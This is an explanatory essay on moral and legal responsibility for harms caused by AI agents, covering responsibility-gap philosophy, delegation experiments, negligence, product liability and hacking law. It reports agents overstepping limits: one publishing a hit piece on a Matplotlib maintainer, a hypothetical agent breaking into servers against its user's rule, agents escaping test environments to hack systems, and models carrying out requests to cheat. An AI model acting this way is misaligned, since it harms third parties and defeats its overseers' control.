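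Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program didn't reliably help either. The second result matters for the problem of many hands because making everyone responsible is an obvious remedy for it. The evidence covers only Claude models and tasks with a built-in conflict between safety and cost, so other teams may behave differently.

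These teams also show why a search for the faulty step can fail. A programmer that did its part correctly but never tested the whole program made no mistake that a log would show. Both conditions used the same model, but somebody had organised the work differently. In a commercial product, the builder would usually organise the work, and the builder's name may not appear in the log.

A company that combines agents from several suppliers could borrow the idea by giving one party the job of checking the whole system and the authority to change it. Rui or the sales team would then know whom to ask first. But a safety lead in that role may do everything possible and still be the first to get the blame when a supplier hides a fault or the deployer refuses to restrict a login.

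## Whether anyone is morally responsible when no one foresaw the harm

Even a complete account of who contributed to Rui's empty rooms might leave him with nobody he could fairly blame.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines would produce more and more cases like this. He started with ordinary machines, whose operating manuals describe what they will do, so people who use a machine as its manual describes have control over it and accept responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. People who burn down their house with a candle have only themselves to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is at fault.

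No manual can describe everything a learning machine will do. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The manufacturer also could not have removed all such errors, because the system learns by trying things that may not work. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power, starts to gallop, and runs into a child.

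The argument has three premises:

1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody has enough control over a learning machine, or can predict its behaviour well enough.
3. It makes no sense to blame the machine.

Therefore, when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame.

Matthias concentrated on the first two premises. The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the whole argument to war in 2007, using the example of an autonomous weapon that kills the wrong person. The commander who launched the weapon did not choose its target, and punishing the weapon is pointless because it can't suffer. *The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) quotes Sparrow's view that blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

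Unlike Matthias's lifts, the model inside a typical AI agent doesn't learn while a customer is using it. But many agents keep notes that affect what they do later, and some can rewrite their own instructions. Developers also have trouble predicting what their agents will do, so the second premise applies to agents about as well as to the lifts.

### Blame for taking a known kind of risk

The first premise doesn't specify whether people must be able to foresee the particular event or only the kind of harm. A driver who texts while driving and hits a cyclist could not have known whom they would hit or when. People still blame the driver, because everyone knows that drivers who text sometimes hit people.

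Matthias considered a similar point in a footnote, where he wrote that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts working almost perfectly, is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to settle who is responsible. That conclusion is too hasty, because the manufacturer can use the statistic to decide whether the risk is acceptable, even without being able to predict which passenger will be stranded. We expect no more than that of drivers. Matthias also allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

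However, taking a known risk is not always wrong. A surgeon knows that some patients will die, but deserves no blame if the operation was worth the risk and the surgeon performed it carefully. The objection narrows the gap but does not close it, because people can still suffer harm from risks that were reasonable to take, or harm of a kind nobody had reason to expect.

Some philosophers find those remaining cases acceptable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a proposal by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI with bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse even when everyone has taken reasonable precautions, and society tolerates this as long as engineers keep the risk to each person as low as they can. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are unavoidable and acceptable, but reply that the comparison assumes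 what it needs to prove, since people have established what reasonable care means for bridges but still disagree about what it means for AI.

That is a good reply for unsettled questions, such as how much testing an AI travel agent needs before a builder sells it, but it is less convincing for simple precautions, such as disconnecting a hacking test from the internet.

### Starting an unpredictable machine

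Calderonio objects to the second premise. He imagines a fully automated car factory that runs only after a person presses a start button. One day a part is missing, and instead of stopping, the robots redesign the car. The person who pressed the button neither chose nor expected the new design. Calderonio argues that this person still had control, because nothing would have happened if the button had not been pressed. Anyone who starts a machine that adapts to its circumstances also knows it may adapt badly. By the same reasoning, Sparrow's commander chose to launch the weapon, could foresee that it might make mistakes, and can be blamed.

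Calderonio also rejects the comparison with parents, because grown children act without anyone activating them, while an AI system always needs someone to start it and give it an input. He answers the objection that people also respond to outside triggers, such as an alarm clock, by saying that a person can hear the alarm and stay in bed.

Calderonio is right that launching the weapon is a controlled act, but deciding whether a machine runs is different from deciding what it does. A driver whose well-maintained car suddenly loses its brakes also pressed a start button, and few people would blame that driver for the crash. If the commander deserves blame, it is for knowingly taking a serious risk, so the argument depends on the earlier point about known risks. Calderonio himself seems undecided. He writes that holding the person at the button entirely responsible for the redesigned car "may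 be too much", but concludes that whoever presses the button assumes full responsibility for the output. He also admits that harms appearing months or years later fit poorly with traditional ideas of fault.

It can also be hard to say who started an agent. Marta set the goal, her firm decided to use the agent, and the builder switched on the service. Some agents also start on a timer and look for work. Someone set the timer, but a week later the decision to leave the agent running matters more, and it is often a better basis for blame because the deployer may by then have seen how the agent behaves.

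### Whether people can blame the machine

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, ran two experiments with 200 participants each. Participants read about bail decisions adapted from real American cases, in which either a person or an AI program had given advice or made the decision. They blamed the AI about as much as the person and held it about equally liable to compensate anyone harmed. They gave the person more responsibility for duties such as protecting the defendant's rights.

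This is evidence that people blame machines, but not that blaming them is fair or useful. The participants thought a program should pay compensation, though it has no money. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, a March 2026 essay by a bioethicist, points out that an agent can simulate regret but can't bear a punishment or repair the damage. Retraining a model after a complaint is a little like correcting a person, but the developer does the work and pays for it. The third premise is therefore well supported, whatever the law might gain from treating an AI system as a legal person.

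### When nobody could have prevented the harm alone

Even if no single party had enough control, responsibility might belong to several parties together, or to whoever arranged their roles. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, note that "responsibility gap" can refer either to harm done by something that isn't a moral agent, as in Matthias's argument, or to a group decision for which no single member is responsible, a version of the problem of many hands.

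Logicians who study responsibility in groups often use a strict definition. A party is responsible for an outcome only if, at some point, it could have guaranteed a different one whatever the others did. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, give the example of two factories that each have 20 kg of pollutant, beside a river where 15 kg will kill the fish. Factory A decides first whether to dump its pollutant, and factory B knows what A did. If A dumps, B can no longer save the fish. But A couldn't have guaranteed their survival by holding back, because B might still have dumped. So if A dumps, neither factory is responsible under this definition.

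Jiang and Naumov say that A is "second-order" responsible, meaning responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for killing the fish. If A had held back, the fish's survival would have depended on B alone, and B would clearly have been responsible for killing them. In their more familiar example, a reviewer who fails to review a conference paper is responsible, but if the conference chair never assigned a reviewer, the chair is. They prove that if *n* parties each act once, in a fixed order, and the harm was avoidable, at least one of them is responsible at some level no higher than *n*.

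In the case of the sales team's rooms, the platform never checked what each login was allowed to do, and the firm later gave its agent an administrator's login. Blaming the model would serve no purpose, so we can leave it out and assume it will overstep its instructions.

- The firm could not have prevented the harm, because without the platform's check an ordinary login would have worked too.
- The platform could not have guaranteed safety by adding the check, because an administrator's login would have passed it.
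- But adding the check would have left the outcome up to the firm, so the platform is second-order responsible.

This improves on the but-for test, which counted neither the firm nor the platform as a cause, but it still clears the firm of all responsibility just because the platform was careless first. The main alternative is to hold responsible the smallest group that could have prevented the harm, here the firm and the platform together. Jiang and Naumov object that sharing responsibility this way invites a "circle of blame", in which each member points to the other.

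Naumov and Tao prove that, when everyone knows what has happened so far, a procedure never leaves a responsibility gap if and only if, at some point on every possible path, one person can settle the outcome either way alone. In one of their examples, a dean who may decide a matter personally passes it to a committee of three, which votes. No committee member can settle the vote alone, but the dean could have settled the matter and is therefore responsible for whatever the committee decides. A manager who could have made a decision but handed it to a team of AI agents is in much the same position.

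The value of these proofs depends on how they define responsibility. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), Jiang and Naumov describe how Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit him from behind. The uncle could have avoided the collision by driving on, but the lorry driver could not have avoided it, because the lorry was too heavy to stop in time. By the strict definition, the uncle is responsible for the collision and the lorry driver isn't. Most people would not blame the uncle for stopping at a yellow light, and they might ask why the lorry was following so closely.

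The result about *n* parties also assumes that everyone knows what the others have done and what will kill the fish. It therefore helps more with the problem of many hands than with Matthias's problem, in which nobody knew what the machine would do.

### Whether a gap would matter

Calderonio lists Daniel Tigard and Peter Königs among the philosophers who reject the idea of a responsibility gap. Tigard titled a 2021 paper *There is no techno-responsibility gap*, and Königs asks in the title of a 2022 paper what the problem is. One reason to doubt that a gap exists, as Lima and colleagues summarise it, is that moral institutions are flexible and can adapt to new technology. Even if a gap exists, it might do little harm. Nobody is to blame when lightning burns down a house, but insurance can still pay for it. Matthias accepts this for ordinary accidents. If a technician loses a remotely controlled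 Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, society blames nobody and bears the cost.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that responsibility gaps do matter and that there are at least four. The examples about Rui are not from their work.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame, because each person has a valid excuse | Everyone took care and nobody expected the agent to hoard rooms |
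| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | Marta can't tell Rui why the agent chose his guesthouse |
| Public accountability | An explanation from a public body for its decisions | The city uses an AI system to license guesthouses and can't explain why it refused Rui |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability and motivation to fulfil it | Nobody at the builder thinks hotel owners are its concern |

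On this view, Matthias described only the first gap and was wrong to treat it as new, because large bureaucracies also cause harm for which no individual is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that this gap is worrying because people who can regularly escape blame have less incentive to be careful, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and the public may look for a scapegoat.

Insurance could solve the problem of compensation. But an agent, unlike lightning, has a builder that can make it safer, so the builder's incentives matter. Closing one gap may also leave the others open. For example, the builder could pay Rui for the whole week without explaining what its agent had done or changing how it works.

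### Blaming the nearest person, or only the machine

Blame often falls on the person closest to the failure, whom the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator of an automated system may absorb the blame for a failure they could do little to prevent, which protects the system and the company that built it.

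People who approve an agent's actions are obvious candidates for blame because they miss most dangerous requests, especially after reviewing dozens of others, as Anthropic's experiment showed. A company could give an employee hundreds of requests a day and then point out that the employee had approved the one that deleted the customer database. Whether it is fair to blame the approver depends partly on whether that person had the information to recognise the danger, enough time to look, and the authority to refuse.

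The opposite mistake is to accept "the agent did it" as a complete answer. Truthdig's essay calls this "responsibility laundering", which resembles the scapegoating of computers that Nissenbaum described in 1996. The essay proposes that every agent have a "human-of-record", a publicly named person who authorises what the agent may do and answers for its actions even if it exceeds that authorisation.

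This would give victims someone to contact, but it could easily create a new crumple zone. A company might choose a junior employee who has no say in how the agent works. The essay's safeguard against this is a requirement that the person have real authority, including an absolute right to stop the agent without penalty. The requirement is sensible, but a right to stop the agent does not help much when the harm takes only seconds.

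### The attack on a Matplotlib volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and it had set this task aside for beginners. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a 1,100-word attack on him, portraying the rejection as prejudice.

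In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reports that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. In another post, *Two Hours of War* (2026), the agent's account, crabby-rathbun, listed monitoring Shambaugh's response and documenting incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights" as next steps.

Nobody traced the agent to its deployer. Shambaugh publicly asked whoever ran it to come forward, and six days after the attack someone did, anonymously. In an account that Shambaugh published, the person described the agent as a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software and said they supervised it mostly through replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment from another person, the deployer usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The deployer denied ordering the attack or reading it before the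 agent published it.

A personality file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down". The agent could edit this file, and the deployer did not know when that instruction had appeared.

An anonymous account like this is hard to verify. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the deployer ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The activity record he compiled fits the first possibility. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into that period.

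The deployer deserves some blame under each of these possibilities, though the amount differs. If the deployer ordered the attack, it was ordinary harassment with an unusual tool. If the agent acted alone, the deployer could not have predicted an attack on Shambaugh in particular. But the deployer had set up an agent to deal with strangers, blog about its work, and reply to people without asking for approval, and could easily have foreseen that such an agent might publish something unfair about somebody. Requiring approval for any post about a named person would probably have prevented the attack and taken little effort.

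Ignorance was an even weaker excuse after the attack appeared. When the agent reported the negative reaction, the deployer replied "you should act more professional" and left it running. The agent later published an apology, but the attack stayed online. The agent also posted a comment disputing that "the operator is responsible", partly because an operator can supposedly do little to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused. The comment also left out the option of switching the agent off.

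Under the start-button argument, the deployer is also to blame, but someone who had read every post before publication would be equally to blame. The argument from known risks explains why this deployer deserves more blame than that person. Higher-order responsibility also fits the case, since the deployer resembles a conference chair who never assigns a reviewer.

Other parties may deserve some of the blame. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free program whose default personality file includes an invitation for the agent to rewrite it, and the models did not refuse to write the attack. However, the deployer had switched between models from several companies so that no one company saw everything the agent was doing, which made it harder for any of them to notice a problem.

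The deployer was to blame in this case but was never held accountable. They chose how much to explain and avoided most of the consequences by staying anonymous. When the news site Ars Technica covered the story, it published quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented. Its reporter apologised and took responsibility, and the site withdrew the article. AI had produced false statements about Shambaugh in both cases, but readers knew whom to hold responsible only in the second.

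### Whether people cheat more when they delegate

An instruction like "you respond, dont ask me" saves time, but it also lets the person giving it claim later that they didn't know. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people take advantage of this kind of deniability. In their first study, 597 Americans each saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and the others delegated the reports to a simple program in one of three ways.

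| How participants made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Most people stayed honest when they had to spell out the lie, but only a minority did when they just had to set a goal. The 15% figure probably overstates the effect, because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, and someone who set it at random would have landed there 14% of the time. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest.

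A second study, with 801 participants, made delegation optional, and the shares were very similar among those who delegated. About half delegated whatever the method, although the researchers had expected more to do so when the method made it easier to deny responsibility. So people took advantage of the distance that delegation gave them, but there is no sign that they delegated in order to get it.

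AI agents usually take instructions in ordinary language, which can be as explicit as a rule or as vague as a goal. In a third study, 390 participants wrote such instructions for both human and AI agents. Participants said that about 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as when people had to write rules. There was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. These results therefore don't justify assuming that 85% of people who give an AI agent a goal want it to cheat.

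The larger difference was in how often the agents carried out requests to cheat. Köbis and colleagues compared human and AI agents in the die-roll task and in a second task, where people could underreport their earnings to avoid a tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25–40% of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Four AI models, the newest from 2024, carried out about 95% of such requests in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' cheating most, but somebody has to write such a ban for each task. Newer models may behave differently.

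A human assistant who refuses to cheat acts as a check, and one who agrees shares the blame, but a machine that agrees provides no check and takes no share of the blame. Delegation can also weaken people's sense of responsibility when no machine is involved. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment in which people chose human agents who would donate the least on their behalf. It also reports that delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative in a game where a group faces a shared loss, so the effect of delegation evidently depends on the task.

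Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions. Marta's travel agent could first ask her whether it may reserve rooms her group won't use. If she said yes, she could no longer tell Rui that the idea had never occurred to her.

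## How the law assigns liability for an agent's actions

A court can order someone to compensate Rui without deciding that anyone deserves blame. Depending on the kind of claim, he might have to prove that somebody was careless, that the agent was a defective product, or only that it acted for Marta's firm. Every claim needs a defendant, so a victim who can't find out whose agent caused the damage usually gets no compensation.

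*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), by a working group convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), applies some of these rules to an invented case. Alice uses a personal assistant agent built by Company Y. The company's terms make users responsible for the agent's actions and warn that it may do unexpected things. Alice keeps her phone number and card details in a document stored with a cloud provider, Z. She always instructs the agent to ask before it does anything sensitive or high-impact. One day she asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight.

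Z's service is down for maintenance when the agent needs the document, so the agent breaks into Z's servers. The break-in prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers suffer identity theft. In its written reasoning, the agent describes the break-in as a high-impact action that would normally require Alice's permission, but notes that she is asleep and the class may fill up. Z, which had industry-standard security, and the customers whose data leaked all want compensation.

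### Negligence and the burning rat

To win a negligence claim, Z must show that a defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss that was not too remote. Foreseeability matters for both duty and remoteness, so a defendant may argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent did.

This argument is weaker than it sounds, as an American case from 1949, *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels*, shows. A young man was cleaning coin-operated machines with petrol in a small room where a gas heater was burning. A rat ran out of a machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back, igniting the petrol fumes. The explosion killed the young man. The Supreme Court of Mississippi upheld a judgment against his employer even though nobody could have predicted the rat, because an explosion is an obvious danger of using petrol near an open flame.

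Courts in Singapore take a similar approach. IMDA gives the example of a company whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company may not have foreseen the theft, but it could have foreseen that the agent would cause financial losses, perhaps through bad trades. Its liability depends largely on how broadly the court describes the harm. Almost anything a trading agent could do wrong would count as "financial loss", but the company might not be liable if the court describes the harm as "loss through theft".

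Apart from the problem of foreseeability, Z has no relationship with Company Y, which can argue that a duty to everyone its agent might affect would be a duty to the whole world. Z can reply that Y intends people to use its agent widely, so it should have outsiders in mind. If a court accepts Z's argument, it must then decide what reasonable care required of each party.

| Party | What it might have done | Complication |
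|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the model not to act illegally; disclosed its weaknesses | It doesn't know how each customer will use the model |
| Tool provider | Blocked websites known to be harmful | Its browser tool worked correctly |
| Company Y | Tested whether the agent follows instructions; built in approvals | It warned users about unexpected actions |
| Alice | Told the agent to ask first; watched it work | She did the first, and the second would have kept her up all night |
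| Z | Kept agents out, for example with a test that only humans pass | It is unclear whether Z should have to plan for other people's agents |

The agent's written reasoning suggests that a clearer instruction from Alice would not have helped, since the agent recognised her rule and broke it. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always accurately describe how it reached its decision, so a court would have to be careful with it.

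The working group also considered whether the loss was too remote. On one view, it was, because breaking into a server is an abnormal escalation from booking a class. On another, the break-in was foreseeable because everyone knows that agents do unexpected things. The second argument is too broad, because expecting that something will go wrong is not the same as foreseeing a particular kind of harm.

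The paper appeared in May 2026. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to a test, and the case became public. A builder would now find it much harder to argue that nobody could foresee an agent breaking into a computer to finish its task. Each published incident makes similar incidents easier to foresee, which strengthens later victims' claims, but the first victims of a new kind of harm have the weakest claims.

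Even with perfect evidence, a court might find that everyone took reasonable care. Z and the strangers would then get nothing from a negligence claim. The working group did not agree on who should bear such a loss and listed the question for further study.

### Dividing the fault

In the rat case, one employer was responsible for the petrol, the heater and the room. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that failures of AI agents are foreseeable as a class and that this helps to establish a duty of care, but he objects that it doesn't settle how to divide the fault. If break-ins are foreseeable to Company Y, they are foreseeable to the model's developer too, so a court can't use foreseeability alone to decide whether one of them should bear 80% of the loss or 20%.

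Courts already have rules for dividing a loss among several careless defendants. Suppose Z loses €100,000 and the court finds Y 60% at fault and the developer 40%. Where the law makes them jointly and severally liable, Z can collect the full amount from either one, which can then recover the other's share. If Y is bankrupt, the developer bears the whole loss. Where each owes only its own share, Y's bankruptcy leaves Z with just the developer's €40,000. Joint liability spares the victim from sorting out the defendants' shares, but the defendants still have to do it, and a wealthy developer may end up paying for a small builder's mistakes.

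Some courts also relax the rules on causation. In *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 California case, two hunters fired carelessly in the same direction and a pellet hit their companion's eye. He couldn't prove who had fired it, so the court required each hunter to show that he hadn't. This approach could help Z if Y and the developer were both careless and each blamed the other. It wouldn't help much if the attacker could be any of a thousand deployers, most of them blameless. Sometimes two careless parties would each escape the "but for" test because of the other, as the firm and the platform did over the sales team's rooms. A court may then ask instead whether each party's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm.

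Yao proposes using the agent's log to find the step where it departed from what the user had authorised. A court would ask four questions about the harmful step:

1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the permissions the agent had?
4. Did it cross a high-risk boundary, for example by affecting a third party, without confirmation?

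In Alice's case, the first two answers are yes, the third is no, and the agent crossed a high-risk boundary without asking. The break-in was therefore an unauthorised means to a goal she really had. This is a reason to examine the role of whoever let the agent take such a step without confirmation, but it doesn't settle how to divide the loss between Y and the developer, because a court can't tell from the log how much each could have done to prevent it. Yao would also allow courts to draw conclusions against a company that controlled the logging and kept poor records, which would at least remove one reason for keeping poor records.

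### Employees, contractors and tools

If Alice employed a human assistant who committed a wrong in the course of the job, she could be liable even if she had chosen and supervised the assistant carefully. She would usually not be liable for harm caused by the way an independent contractor does its work, such as when a removal firm chooses its own route and damages a wall. An employer can also avoid liability when an employee departs substantially from the job for the employee's own purposes, which is known as a "frolic".

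Yao applies these distinctions to agents. In one of his examples, a man asked an agent to arrange for him to give a talk at the World Economic Forum in Davos, or failing that to meet people there. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He told the organisers he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao compares him to somebody hiring a contractor, because he chose the result and left the means to the agent. Liability for the means should therefore fall on the developer or deployer that let the agent make large commitments without confirmation. If an agent abandons its user's goal altogether, Yao treats this as a frolic, which ends the user's liability and leaves the developer liable for a defective product.

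One weakness of the comparison with contractors is that a victim can sue a contractor but not an agent. The comparison could also reward users for vague instructions, since the less they specify, the less they control how the agent does the task. Yao partly answers this second problem by assigning more of the fault to users who knowingly grant blanket authority.

According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a leading restatement of American agency law instead treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so a company can't claim that its program went on a "frolic", acting for its own purposes outside the company's business. This gives the victim someone identifiable to sue. But calling the agent Alice's tool doesn't show that she did anything wrong with it. A driver, for example, isn't liable for every accident involving their car.

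Companies have had little success blaming the tool. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. He took the airline to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia, which understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay, as The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* recounts.

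*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was an easy case in most respects. The chatbot was on the airline's own website, the customer relied on what it told him, and nobody else was involved. The case is good authority for holding a company to what its chatbot tells customers, although as a small claims decision it doesn't bind other courts. It gives little guidance on who is liable when an agent built by four companies and used by one person harms a stranger.

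California's AB 316 puts a similar principle into statute. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. Company Y could not defend itself by arguing that the agent chose to break in, but it could still argue that the break-in was unforeseeable or that the developer was mostly to blame.

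### Product liability

A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them. This is fairly simple when a kettle explodes, but harder when an agent completes thousands of tasks safely and then causes serious harm, because a rare failure may reflect either a defect or the best performance anyone can currently achieve.

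It also used to be unclear whether software was a product. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly includes software and AI systems. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so the older rules may still apply to an agent already on sale. When courts assess whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after sale, and a manufacturer can be liable for defects caused by its own updates.

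The directive's most useful provisions for victims of AI agents concern evidence. If a claimant makes a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant records. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

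However, the directive would do little for the victims in the Singapore case, even if they all lived in Europe. Only natural persons can claim, so the cloud provider is excluded. The directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised harm to mental health, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Leaked data and money lost to identity thieves don't qualify on their own, nor does the income Rui lost from empty rooms. Someone whose family photographs an agent had deleted would have a much better claim.

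In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered more of these losses and made it easier to prove fault under national law. If a claimant showed that a defendant had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could in certain conditions have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so each country's own rules still mostly govern claims for purely financial loss.

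A federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies proceed in 2025, Dickinson Wright reports. The proposed AI LEAD Act would go further and classify AI systems as products nationwide, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Singapore's product liability rules are narrow and don't cover losses from AI, and the working group cautioned against extending them without further study.

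### Crimes that require intent

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. It also lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000. Alice intended only to book a class, and nobody at Company Y knew about the break-in. Law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that existing law makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for an agent's hacking when no human intended it (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*).

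*Amazon v. Perplexity* raised the related question of who "accesses" a computer when an agent does the browsing. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon. Comet sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

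On 4 August 2026 a federal appeals court cancelled the injunction. The hacking law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the judges regarded the assistant as a tool, so they concluded that the user had accessed Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the judges also relied on the principle that courts should read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's interpretation might have made people criminals simply for using an AI browser.

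The judges kept the ruling narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," they wrote (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the branch of law that includes negligence, and noted that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. The result also depended on how Perplexity had built its product, and might have been different if the company's own servers had contacted Amazon.

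A software industry group supported Amazon's request for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling "creates profound uncertainty" about when operators are liable for their agents' actions, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). On 10 September, the court refused to rehear the case, Everything-PR reports. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, expects courts to look more closely at how much a provider does for its users. He expects them to treat the provider as the one who acted once its involvement passes some undefined point.

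The ruling is awkward to apply to the Singapore case. If the user is the one who accesses a computer, then Alice accessed Z's servers, but she didn't intend to. Company Y did not access them, provided its product works like Perplexity's. An American court could easily find that nobody had committed a crime.

In October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, to deal with this gap. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes its main provisions:

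- Operators would be liable if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking.
- Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards.
- The federal attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop either of them.

It is unclear whose recklessness counts under the first provision, since an agent has no state of mind in the legal sense. Hawley's own description, that users should be liable when they deploy agents recklessly, is easier to apply. Alice would probably not be liable under it, because she told her agent to ask first.

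The second provision is stricter than it looks, because most leading models can now hack to some degree and their developers all have reason to know it. Liability would therefore depend almost entirely on what "reasonable safeguards" means. That is close to the ordinary negligence standard, but with the possibility of prison. The threat might well get executives' attention, but juries would have to convict or acquit based on a technical question on which engineers disagree. The bill wouldn't help Rui, since the agent that booked his rooms didn't hack anything.

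Courts may clarify existing law before Congress passes new legislation. Dickinson Wright describes two suits against OpenAI. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology is suing under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws, and OpenAI is contesting the claim. Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and is asking the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures that a third party has approved.

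According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, although some lawyers argue that its exemption for research covers such tests. A fine would not compensate anyone the agents had harmed.

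### Contracts that pass the risk to customers

Companies can agree beforehand on how to divide losses instead of leaving it to the courts. IMDA gives the example of a company that lets agents buy goods and reviews the purchases once a week. The company could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within that week.

Customers with less bargaining power usually have to accept the provider's terms. Dickinson Wright quotes new commercial terms from a major AI provider that make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Company Y's terms make Alice responsible in much the same way. If every company in the chain passes the risk on, most of it ends up with the person who knows least about how the agent works.

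Such terms bind only the people who agree to them. Z's other customers never accepted Y's terms, so they can still sue Y, although a court might treat the warning to users as evidence that Y took some care. The terms could still determine who ultimately bears the loss. For example, Rui might win a claim against Marta's firm, but the firm might have given up any right to recover the money from the builder.

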